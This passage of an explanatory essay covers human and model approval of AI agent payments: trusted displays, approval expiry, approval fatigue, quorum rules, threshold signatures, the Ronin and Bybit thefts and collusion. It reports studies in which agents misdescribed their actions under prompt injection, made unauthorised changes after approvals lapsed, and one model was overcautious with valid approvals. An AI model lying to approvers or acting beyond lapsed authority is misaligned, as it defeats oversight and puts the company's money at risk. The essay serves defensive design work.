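The 30% is a poor measure of the models' judgement because some of the agent's descriptions left out everything suspicious. One attack had a description identical to that of a harmless request, so no approver could have told them apart. With the trusted display, the models did worst when the agent had replaced a value with a plausible alternative, but they still refused 88% of the time.

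Most of the 16% refusal rate on harmless requests came from the test's design. To avoid using real content, the test used placeholder text for messages and files. The trusted display showed this text, and many models reasonably refused because the agent was about to send a placeholder. This was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, and without those the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the gain in security, because the models would still have caught 92% of attacks if every refusal that mentioned the placeholder counted as a miss.

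A trusted display can also fail when the agent's own explanation appears beside it. The study replayed 609 attacks from the AgentDojo test suite in which the agent lied about its action. With a simulated approver who compared the displayed action with the task, attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3% when the approver saw the trusted display. With an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it appeared on the page, attacks still succeeded 54% of the time despite the trusted display. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%.

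The 15 models behaved more like the first approver, since removing the explanation changed at most two of any model's 34 decisions. The explanation may influence people more, so leaving it out seems safer for payments, where the amount, the account and finance's own records contain nearly everything an approver needs.

### Whether a second device helps

Using a phone for approvals added no measurable benefit in these experiments, which compared ASU with a version that showed the same trusted display on the agent's own machine and used no signature. The two had the same results in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 combinations of scripted attack and approver. The three exceptions came from ASU's "allow similar" option, which the other version lacked.

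The result is weak evidence about whether a phone is worth having, because no experiment let the attacker change the display on the agent's machine. An attacker who can only steer the model with injected text can't change that display, but one who controls the orchestrator's machine can use it to show finance a false payment. A company worried about that second attacker still needs a separate device. An auditor also needs the phone's signature to verify the approval later.

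The "allow similar" option had mixed effects. In one attack, the agent tried to use an existing approval for a new recipient. With a fairly attentive simulated approver, the option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero because the gateway blocked the new recipient. With a careless approver, it raised the rate from 30% to 70% because one careless approval also covered later actions.

### When an approval lapses before the action runs

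An approval can name the exact payment and still be out of date. If finance approves a payment on Monday and learns on Wednesday that the supplier's account was compromised, the hash still matches because the amount and account number haven't changed. The hash doesn't cover facts outside the payment or whether the approvers are still willing to let it go ahead.

Santos-Grueiro's CommitGate design checks the whole basis for an action when the action takes effect. The approval must still be live and must name that exact action. The facts it relied on must still be true, any steps that had to come first must be complete, and the workflow that requested the action must still be active.

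All of this evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose finance approves a payment while version 7 of the supplier's record is current. The record changes to version 8, and finance approves the payment again based on version 8, then withdraws that second approval. The first approval is still live, but it is based on version 7. If a gate checked separately whether any approval was live and whether any approval matched the current record, the first approval would pass one check and the second would pass the other, even though no live approval covers the payment under version 8. CommitGate rejects this combination because each piece of evidence identifies the approval it belongs to.

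If the gate does its check a second before the payment runs, finance may withdraw its consent in that second. CommitGate therefore requires the service that makes the change to do the check and the change in one indivisible step.

This is harder when approvals and payments live in different systems. In that case the approval service issues a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact action that works once. The other service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. A reservation can outlive the approval behind it, but not for long. If it lasts τ seconds and each system's clock is within ε seconds of the correct time, the action must happen within

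τ + 2ε

seconds of issue. With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, a withdrawal could come up to 32 seconds too late to stop the payment. At the invoice company, the executor can check the approval just before it calls the bank, but only the bank could make the check and the payment a single step.

A simpler approach is to tell the agent that its approval no longer holds and rely on it to stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, an approval or another required fact changed, and the agent either got no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task by making an unauthorised change when nothing outside the model stopped it.

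| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter blocked some runs. The three strongest models nearly always obeyed a notice, so sending one is worthwhile. But only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool, and a compromised orchestrator could drop the notice. No unauthorised change went through when the service itself made the check, but that result follows from the design and isn't a finding about the models.

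Ordinary tests of agents can miss this problem. In three customer-service tasks from an existing test suite, all five models made at least one change after the approval was no longer valid. The suite's official scoring counted those runs as successes because it checked only the final state of the database.

CommitGate adds less than a millisecond on average, but it can check only the facts listed in its policy. If the company's policy doesn't include a check for stolen-account reports, Monday's approval will still release the money on Wednesday, even if someone has reported the account stolen in between.

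### How carefully people read requests

The tests in *Approve What, Exactly?* involved no people, and the paper makes no claim about how often people catch attacks. This is a big gap because many products depend on people. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve actions as they came up. They argue that this gives strong protection but puts the heaviest burden on users. The usual result is approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same decline among users of its coding agent.

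Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them.

Anthropic also reports a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

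The dangerous command was on the screen in front of these people, so they weren't deceived and a trusted display would not have helped. A second reviewer would also have added little to the automated check. The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%. People might do better if a filter passed them only a few requests.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval in its own product, and the testers had less reason to care because they weren't working on their own code. The figures may therefore understate how careful people are with their own money, although other studies also find a problem.

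In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% compared with 43%). That may be because heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more requests, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Either way, the result gives little reason to expect that warning staff about fraud will be enough.

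*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without a software background. Each supervised 18 actions by a simulated agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

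The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, yet this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the request arrived. They then usually said yes, and had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. So cutting the number of requests doesn't by itself make people more careful with the ones that remain.

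Repeated requests make carelessness more dangerous. If an approver wrongly consents to a bad request with probability p, and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one wrong consent in k requests is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each of an attacker's requests has a 20% chance of being approved, the chance of at least one approval is 49% after three requests and 89% after ten. ASU allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. In simulation, repeated requests succeeded every time without limits like these and 45% to 60% of the time with them.

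Users also need to be able to tell from a request what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Such requests typically show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever the script contains.

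Software can make things worse by learning from bad approvals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that someone who keeps approving the same kind of action may be tired rather than expressing a lasting preference. If finance approves ten payments in a row on a Friday afternoon, the gate shouldn't start letting payments through without approval.

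None of these studies tested finance staff approving company payments. Finance staff may handle fewer requests than developers and have more reason to read each one. The surveyed developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check. The invoice company could help its approvers in the same way by showing the account number in the payment next to the one in finance's own records, and by stating clearly when finance has no record of the supplier.

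## What a single compromised approver can and cannot do

Showing finance the account number from its own records does not protect against a compromised approver. Suppose the attacker controls Carl, one of the invoice company's three approvers, while the other two, Ana and Ben, are honest. When the forged $12,000 invoice arrives, Carl consents. The gate requires one more consent, so the payment goes through only if Ana or Ben also approves it.

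### The authority cut

The authority cut, from *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measures how many approvers an attacker has to control. It starts from the check that ordinary code makes before an action x runs. Let π be the proof of approval that comes with the request, and let S(π) be the set of people whose genuine signatures are in it. Two signatures from the same person count once. Let 𝒬 be the policy's list of groups whose joint consent is enough for x. The check is

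Verify(π) = 1 if Bind(π) and Fresh(π) are true and some group Q in 𝒬 lies within S(π); otherwise 0.

Bind(π) means that the signatures cover this exact claim, object, version, scope and action. Fresh(π) means that the proof is within its time limits. The authority cut is the size of the smallest group on the list:

κ = min |Q|, over all Q in 𝒬.

The invoice company's list has three groups (Ana and Ben, Ana and Carl, Ben and Carl), so its cut is two. The definition takes the minimum because an attacker will choose the group that is easiest to compromise. If the company adds an emergency rule that lets the finance director release any payment alone, the cut falls to one for every payment that needs approval, even if the director never uses the rule. Payments within the limits need no approver, so their cut is effectively zero.

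The cut is a guarantee only under four assumptions:

1. Approvers control their credentials independently, and nobody can forge or share them.
2. Honest approvers don't sign false claims that they have no support for.
3. Compromised approvers can sign any well-formed false claim.
4. The code that checks the proof can't find out for itself whether the claim is true.

Assumptions 3 and 4 are pessimistic, so the company is safer if they are wrong. But it loses protection if assumption 1 or assumption 2 is wrong. The code must also check every request and refuse a proof that somebody has already used.

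The cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to get a false claim accepted. The paper tested it on 80 tasks with Llama 4 Maverick as the agent. When fewer signers than the cut were compromised, the agent never acted on a false claim. When the number compromised equaled the cut, it did so every time. The agent also completed every task in which the claim was true. These results held with one signer, with two required signers and with any two of three.

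This confirms that the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence about how models behave. Nobody could build a valid proof of a false claim below the cut. At the cut, neither Llama nor the tool had any information that distinguished a false claim from a true one. Llama was also the only model to pass a screening test that could exclude models for being too cautious.

In an earlier study in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 5 was so cautious under the two-of-three rule that it requested the approved action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true. With two compromised signers, it requested the action on a false claim in 3.3% of cases under two-of-three, compared with 33.3% under a rule with two required signers. The cut, meaning the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise, is two under both rules. The 3.3% rate is not evidence of better security, because the model rarely acted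 on genuine approvals either. It would be better for the company to have ordinary code release the payment once the consents are in than to ask a model whether two out of three is enough.

### What Carl can do

| Power | One-of-one | Two-of-two | Two-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise a payment alone | Yes | No | No |
| Block a payment that colleagues support | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leak what the requests contain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
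| Mislead colleagues | There are none | Yes | Yes |
| Back their own proposal | Yes, and it runs | Yes, but it needs one more consent | Yes, but it needs one more consent |

Carl can't supply Ana's consent, because the gate requires a signature from the key on her phone. His own consent can count towards a $12,000 payment, but he can't use it to widen the policy by raising the $5,000 limit or adding a fourth approver.

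*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proves a similar result for robots that take instructions from a language model. In its design, a high-risk action needs approval from at least t of n supervisors. An attacker who controls fewer than t supervisors has a negligible chance of getting an unauthorised high-risk action through the approval check. Each approval is bound to one action and can't be reused. The theorem covers forgery, but not an honest supervisor signing something false. The paper also excludes authorised operators who turn malicious.

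Adding approvers makes leaks more likely. If each approver has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of three is compromised is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A single compromised approver can copy the supplier names, amounts and account numbers in the requests it receives. The company should therefore send each approver only the information needed for the decision.

Carl can also lie to his colleagues, for example by telling Ana that he has already phoned the supplier. Models may give such claims too much weight. When *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* added a verified signature and a statement of delegated authority to a claim in a study of 24 tasks, Claude requested the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often. The increase was about as large for false claims as for true ones. A later test showed models only the signer's identity, which didn't consistently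 make them more likely to act. The statement of authority may therefore have had more effect than the verified name.

Carl may be able to start a payment as well as approve one. He could send the agent a fake invoice and then approve the payment. The company can bar people from approving their own proposals, but then only Ana and Ben are left to approve Carl's. For those payments the rule becomes two-of-two, so either of them can block a legitimate one unless the company adds a fourth approver.

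### When an honest approver makes a mistake

Assumption 2 matters more once somebody is compromised. Suppose each honest approver wrongly consents to a forged invoice 20% of the time, independently of the others. If all three approvers are honest, the chance that at least two of them make this mistake is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

If Carl is compromised, the attacker needs only one mistake from either Ana or Ben. The chance of that is

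1 − 0.8² = 36%.

A single honest approver would have released the money only 20% of the time. So two-of-three approval with one compromised approver can be worse than relying on one honest person, because the attacker needs only one of the two honest approvers to make a mistake.

The company could let any refusal stop a payment. Ana and Ben would then both have to make the mistake, and the chance would fall to 4%. But Carl could also stop any payment. A reasonable compromise is for a refusal to trigger a phone call to the supplier before the other two consents can release the money.

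### How many approvers to have

Let f be the number of compromised approvers that the company wants to withstand. A k-of-n rule has to meet two conditions.

- **Safety:** f compromised approvers must not be enough to authorise a payment, so k ≥ f + 1.
- **Availability:** if f approvers refuse everything, the others must still be able to approve a payment, so n − f ≥ k.

Together, the safety and availability conditions require n ≥ 2f + 1, where n is the number of approvers and f is the number that may be compromised. For f = 1, the smallest solution is two-of-three approval. One-of-one fails the safety condition, and two-of-two fails the availability condition. Withstanding two compromised approvers requires three-of-five.

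*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) gives the equivalent condition, n > 2f, for factual checks, where every correct approver eventually reaches the same answer. The condition is n > 3f if correct approvers may reasonably disagree, or if the agent can show different versions of an action to different approvers.

The stricter condition matters because a two-of-three rule allows a fraud in which neither honest approver does anything wrong. Suppose the company owes a supplier $12,000. Carl arranges for two payment requests for the same bill, one to the supplier's old bank account and one to its new account. Ana sees only the first request and consents to it, Ben sees only the second and consents to it, and Carl consents to both. The gate counts two valid consents for each payment, so $24,000 leaves the company, and half of it is stolen if Carl's accomplice controls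 the old account.

A larger quorum can prevent this. Any two groups of k approvers, chosen from the same n, have at least 2k − n members in common. If

2k − n > f,

at least one of those common members is honest and won't knowingly sign both payments. Under two-of-three, 2k − n is 1, which isn't greater than f = 1. Under three-of-four it is 2, and the company can still pay its bills if one approver refuses everything. Combining this condition with n − f ≥ k gives n > 3f, which is the stricter condition in Zanolini.

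The simpler solution is for the executor to record each bill it pays and refuse any later payment for the same bill. This works if all payments go through one executor and the check and the record happen in a single step. The executor also has to detect when two requests are for the same bill. An attacker can change the invoice number, so the executor should match requests by purchase order as well. For the invoice company, this is probably safer than adding a fourth approver, who might not remember a similar payment from three weeks earlier.

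### Splitting one key among the approvers

The gate can collect separate signatures and count them, or the approvers can use a threshold signature. In a threshold signature, each approver holds a share of one signing key, and producing a signature takes any two of the three shares. If the bank accepts such signatures, it can reject a payment with too few consents even when the company's gate has miscounted them.

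Under a two-of-three rule, the secret key is the height at which a line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each approver's share is a different point on that line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point is consistent with every possible key. For a threshold of t, a curve of degree t − 1 replaces the line. In practice, the approvers never reconstruct the key. Each produces a partial signature, and software combines these into a complete signature.

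*From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (Wang, Tan et al., 2026) describes several levels of security against an attacker who controls c signers, where c is less than t. At the weakest level, the attacker gets no partial signatures from honest signers on the message being forged. The next level allows up to t − c − 1. With t = 2 and Carl compromised (c = 1), that number is zero, so a single partial signature from Ana or Ben completes the payment. Cryptography ensures that one of them signed, but it can't show whether that person understood the payment.

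The highest level also protects honest signers from being framed. FROST2, an efficient threshold scheme, doesn't reach it, because an attacker can obtain a valid signature in the name of a group even though an honest member never signed. The attacker still needs enough signers to reach the threshold, so the money is no easier to steal, but an auditor might blame Ana for a payment she never saw. Wang and colleagues propose a version that fixes this and runs at about the same speed.

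Who holds the shares also matters. *Guardian*, a wallet design for AI agents on blockchains, gives one share to the agent, one to a component that enforces policy and one to a person. Any two can sign, so the authority cut is two, though each pair has different authority. But if the threat model lets the agent propose anything, the attacker can already use the agent's share and needs only one more. In normal operation, the protection therefore comes entirely from the policy component.

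### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose each approver independently has a 5% chance of being compromised when the attacker strikes. The attacker can authorise a payment by controlling at least k approvers, or block one by controlling at least n − k + 1.

| Rule | Chance that the attacker can authorise | Chance that the attacker can block |
|---|---|---|
| One-of-one | 5% | 5% |
| Two-of-two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
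| Two-of-three | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Two-of-four | 1.40% | 0.05% |
| Three-of-four | 0.05% | 1.40% |

When two of three approvers must consent, the risk of theft is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%, about a seventh of the risk with one approver. If a company adds a fourth approver to cover holidays but still requires only two consents, the risk nearly doubles because the attacker has six pairs to choose from instead of three.

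Now add a 2% chance of some event that gives the attacker all the approvers at once. The risk under two-of-three becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 ≈ 2.7%.

Nearly three-quarters of that risk comes from the shared cause. If training staff and securing their phones cuts each approver's own risk from 5% to 1%, the total only falls to about 2.0%. Halving the shared risk instead would bring the total to about 1.7%. Unless the shared risk falls, no choice of k and n can get the total below 2%, so beyond a certain point the company gains more from finding what its approvers share than from adding approvers.

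### Ronin: five keys and one way in

Ronin is a blockchain associated with the game company Sky Mavis. In 2022, withdrawals through its bridge to the Ethereum blockchain needed signatures from five of nine validators, servers that each hold a signing key. On 23 March, an attacker used signatures from five validators to withdraw 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token pegged to the dollar.

According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the attacker compromised one Sky Mavis employee and used that access to reach the company's systems, which held four of the nine keys. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to a separate organisation, Axie DAO. In November 2021, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign some transactions for it during a period of heavy use. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the attacker could still use it from inside Sky Mavis's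 systems.

Withdrawals from Ronin required five validator signatures, but breaking into one company, Sky Mavis, was enough to get all five. Ronin had set the threshold at five to maintain availability, because some validators had trouble keeping up with the chain, according to its *Community Alert* (2022). After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. The five signatures available through Sky Mavis would not have met that threshold, but any two validators could now stop withdrawals by going offline.

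Ronin blamed the small number of validators and planned to add more. More validators help only if other organisations run them and can't sign for one another. The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Ronin had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, so nothing besides the signing rule limited or revealed the loss.

### Bybit: several signers and one web page

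In February 2025, attackers took about $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without needing to steal a signing key. The exchange's wallet required at least three signers, according to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. The signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer in the web interface of Safe, the wallet's provider, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

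Somebody apparently replaced a file on Safe's website on 19 February, according to an investigators' report quoted in The Daily Hodl (2025). The new code targeted Bybit's wallet and was set to run at the exchange's next transaction, which came two days later. The security firm Sygnia traced the cause to Safe's infrastructure and had found no compromise of Bybit's own, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Safe's preliminary report attributed the breach to one developer's laptop, as summarised in CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. The attackers used active login tokens to get around multi-factor authentication.

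The signers may all have been honest, but the altered page deceived every one of them. A fourth or fifth signer would have helped little if they had checked the transaction on the same page. Ronin's keys violated the authority cut's assumption of independent control, and Bybit's display violated its assumption that honest approvers don't sign false claims.

### Finding the real cut at the invoice company

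The company can look for similar weaknesses by listing everything its approvers share and asking how many consents an attacker would gain by controlling it. The real cut is the smallest number of these takeovers that produces two consents. Several ordinary arrangements would reduce it to one:

- **One administrator.** An administrator who can register approvers' phones could register two of their own and approve anything. The company should require two existing approvers to consent to any change in the list, and should notify all of them.
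- **One display.** If all three approvers read the same page from the same server, an attacker who controls the server can deceive them all. One of them could check the payee in the bank's own app instead.
- **One person with two keys.** Ben might leave his phone and PIN with Carl before a holiday. The gate would count two approvers and have no way to know that there was only one. Temporary permissions should expire automatically, unlike the one at Axie DAO.
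- **One underlying model.** If two of the approvers are copies of the same language model, text that persuades one copy will probably persuade the other.

### Panels of model approvers

A company can cheaply add more model approvers to catch mistakes, but studies of models as judges suggest that the benefit runs out quickly, because the models tend to be wrong about the same things. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

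A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found a correlation of 0.36 and about 2.6 effective votes. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.36 a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.8 votes.

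Choosing models from different developers helps, but not enough to make their errors independent. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 between judges in the same model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that neither model family nor prompt style explained the shared errors in any simple way. These figures describe mistakes on ordinary items, so they don't measure security directly, because an attacker would look for cases where every judge fails.

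*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tested panels of models as a safeguard for agents that manage cloud systems. The mixed panel used different models in different roles, such as security auditor and backup reviewer. It gave more weight to reliable models and let critical roles veto a change. The unsafe changes in the tests included deleting the only usable backup and opening administrative access to the public internet.

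| Who decides | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Copies of one model did no better than a model checking its own work. But this comparison exaggerates the value of mixing models, because the panel of copies used only a compact model, while the mixed panel could also use leading ones. Roles also mattered a lot. The mixed panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes when He and Yu gave every model the same generic role, and 3.7% when they removed vetoes.

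The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials. The researchers generated the scenarios from templates, and none of the scenarios involved financial transactions. In a simulation, the panel's rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% when errors were independent to 8.4% when they were fully correlated.

Zanolini tested attacks on payment approval and found that the record an approver reads can matter more than the model it runs on. The main experiments used twelve small models from four families, divided among three sources of evidence. Every attack that reliably made a model approve a fraud came through one of those sources and affected only the models that read it. Two models from different developers therefore provide little more protection than one if both read the same forged document.

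One response is to count the sources behind the approvals instead of the votes. A rule that required approvals based on at least two sources was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked fewer correct payments (0.9% compared with 7.4%). It still failed the study's worst-case test because one planted note led so many models to refuse a correct payment that the remaining approvals all relied on one source. Adding ordinary code that compares the payment's fields solved this for the attacks in the study, since planted text can't change how the code makes that comparison.

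The invoice company can divide the evidence among people in the same way. One approver could compare the invoice with the purchase order, while another compares the account number with finance's own records. But under a plain two-of-three rule, consent from Carl and a colleague who saw only the forged invoice would release the money. The gate should therefore require the account check on every payment, in addition to the two consents.

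## Why collusion and coercion are usually left out of scope

Checking the account number would not stop Carl if Ana joined him, because finance staff also keep the record of checked accounts. They could add an accomplice's account to the record on Monday and approve a $12,000 payment to that account on Tuesday. The payment would also go through if both were honest but somebody had threatened their families. In either case the approvals are real, and designs for securing agents usually offer no guarantees against collusion or coercion.

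### What published threat models exclude

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that runs agents on a user's own machine and checks each tool call against a policy. The software does not defend against an attacker who already controls that machine. The table lists this exclusion alongside those of designs from earlier sections.

| Source | Excluded case, as worded | Example at the invoice company |
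|---|---|---|
| *Approve What, Exactly?* | "A human who knowingly approves a harmful action that is displayed truthfully" | Ana approves a payment she knows is a fraud |
| *Approve What, Exactly?* | "compromise of the user's phone" | Malware on Ben's phone signs for him |
| *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* | "Multi-agent collusion, side channels, and supply-chain compromise" | The invoice agent and a fraud-checking agent work together |
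| Aljumaily and colleagues | "covert channels, denial of service" | Somebody floods the mailbox and no supplier gets paid |
| Santos-Grueiro | "issuers that sign dishonestly" | The approval service vouches for a consent that nobody gave |
| *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* | "false claims authenticated by sufficiently compromised signer coalitions" | Two approvers confirm a delivery that never came |
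| Jin and colleagues | "a fully compromised host system, kernel, or operating-system account" | An intruder has administrator rights on the gate's machine |

The reasons differ. Agentao's policy check runs on the host's operating system, so whoever controls the host can switch it off. Aljumaily and colleagues promise that no unauthorised action runs, and an attacker who blocks every action doesn't break that promise. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* gives no reason for leaving out collusion, but it quotes an industry analysis of how agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by passing them through one another.

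The first of these clauses covers an approver who was coerced, though none of the clauses mentions coercion explicitly. It also covers an approver who took a bribe, and a company would want to respond to those two people very differently.

Exclusions also add up when a company combines designs. If the invoice company ran its agent on Agentao and collected approvals on phones, a takeover of the host and malware on a phone would both be out of scope. Somebody would have to address each one separately.

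### What a signature check can know

Suppose the gate receives two valid signatures for the $12,000 payment. The signers may have checked the invoice, agreed to steal the money and split it, or signed because someone in the room forced them to. The proof of approval, π, can be identical in all three cases, so if Verify(π) = 1 for the honest approval, it is also 1 for the collusive and coerced ones. Stronger cryptography would not help, because each signature did come from its owner's phone.

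A payment made through collusion can also comply with the company's policy, which treats a payment above the limits as authorised if two of the three approvers have signed it. If Carl and Ana both sign, the payment meets that definition, so to call it theft the company has to point to something outside the rule, such as the fact that it never owed anyone $12,000. Changing the number of signatures required only changes how many approvers would have to collude, because any group that can approve a good payment can also approve a bad one.

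Separation of duty makes that group harder to assemble, because Carl and Ana would also need accomplices in the buying department and the warehouse. But the gate can enforce separation of duty only if someone outside the conspiracy keeps the records.

Signatures still provide attribution. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a signed record of human decisions about halted agents. Someone who holds a valid key can sign a malicious decision and the record will verify, but it will also show who signed and that the system didn't generate the decision itself. The design has an optional k-of-n version and leaves other precautions, such as review through a separate channel, to whoever deploys it.

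Attribution should deter Carl, who does not want to leave proof of his theft. It is much less useful against coercion, because the proof implicates the victim. If Ana signs under threat, the record shows that she approved the payment and contains nothing to support her explanation.

### Whether the exclusions hide likely attacks

One objection is that a threat model can look strong by leaving out what criminals actually do, and fraud statistics give this some support. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, analyses 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. The median loss was $55,000 for frauds by one person, $324,000 for frauds by three or more, and $104,000 across all cases. If nearly everyone acted alone, the overall median would probably be closer to $55,000, so frauds with several perpetrators are unlikely to be rare.

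Billing schemes, the category closest to the forged invoice, appeared in 21% of cases. More than half of the frauds happened because the organisation lacked controls or someone overrode existing ones.

These numbers come from cases that fraud examiners had investigated, so they exclude frauds that nobody noticed. The gap in losses also doesn't prove that collusion makes a theft six times bigger, because a large theft may need more people.

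Violent coercion is rarer, and the best counts come from cryptocurrency. Muncaster (2026), in *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses*, reports an estimate of $30 million for the year up to early August from Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain transactions. Moyo (2026), in *Crypto holders becoming targets for kidnappers*, reports Chainalysis's figure of $58 million for all of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Physical attacks against crypto holders, including kidnap and assault, up 75%* cites a lower Bloomberg count of $41 million across 72 confirmed attacks in 2025, and warns that some victims never go to the authorities. Both 2025 totals are small next to the $1.4 billion that attackers took from Bybit in one deception. But financial losses don't measure the harm to victims, and a company that asks its staff to hold approval keys has a duty to them as well as to its finances.

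The objection is partly right. The frequency of collusion matters a great deal to the company, which loses the same money whether or not the attack was in scope. But signature checks can't stop collusion, however common it is. Designers can honestly exclude it if they hand it to somebody who can do something about it.

### Six measures and four cases

The company can take several measures without knowing why an approver said yes. It can raise k, cap the total, vary which approvers it asks, give approvers a secret way to signal duress, and audit payments afterwards. It can also hold approved payments for a day and let certain people cancel them. How much each measure helps depends on who caused the bad approval.

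| Measure | Two approvers collude | An approver colludes with whoever runs the agent | An outsider threatens an approver | A superior presses an approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher k | They need a third person | No help if the operator controls the gate | The attacker needs more victims | Little help if all of them have the same boss |
| Delay with a right to cancel | An honest colleague can stop the payment | Helps if the bank runs it | No quick money | Helps if somebody outside the hierarchy can cancel |
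| Amount cap | Slows the loss | Helps if the bank sets it | A smaller prize | Helps if the superior can't raise it |
| Rotation | An honest approver may get the request | No help if the operator chooses | Harder to know whom to threaten | Little help within one department |
| Duress signal | No help | No help | Can raise an alarm, at some risk | Can carry a private objection |
| Later audit | Can find the fraud, often late | Needs records from the bank | Too late, though it may clear the victim | Helps if the auditor doesn't answer to the superior |

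### Two approvers who agree to steal

A three-of-three rule would force Carl and Ana to recruit Ben, who might report them, but any one approver could then block a payment.

A delay gives Ben much of the same power with fewer drawbacks. The gate holds each approved payment for one working day and notifies all three approvers, any of whom can cancel it. It checks for cancellations at the moment of payment, as Santos-Grueiro's CommitGate does. The delay fails if Ben ignores the notices, which is likely if he gets thirty a day and all of them have been fine for a year. Carl can also abuse the delay by cancelling honest payments, but he has to do so openly and can't gain any money from it.

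The company has no limit on payments that two people approve, so Carl and Ana could empty the account in an afternoon. A cap of $50,000 in any seven days would prevent that, but on its own it would only slow them down. The typical fraud in ACFE's data ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, and in that time they could take $2.6 million without exceeding the cap.

Rotation attacks the conspiracy more directly. Suppose the gate picks two approvers at random for each payment, one refusal ends the attempt, and an honest approver wrongly consents 20% of the time. With three approvers, the gate picks both Carl and Ana a third of the time, and otherwise they need a mistake from Ben:

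1/3 + 2/3 × 0.2 ≈ 47%.

With five approvers there are ten possible pairs. One contains both thieves, six contain one of them and three contain neither, so their chance on a single attempt is

0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2² ≈ 23%.

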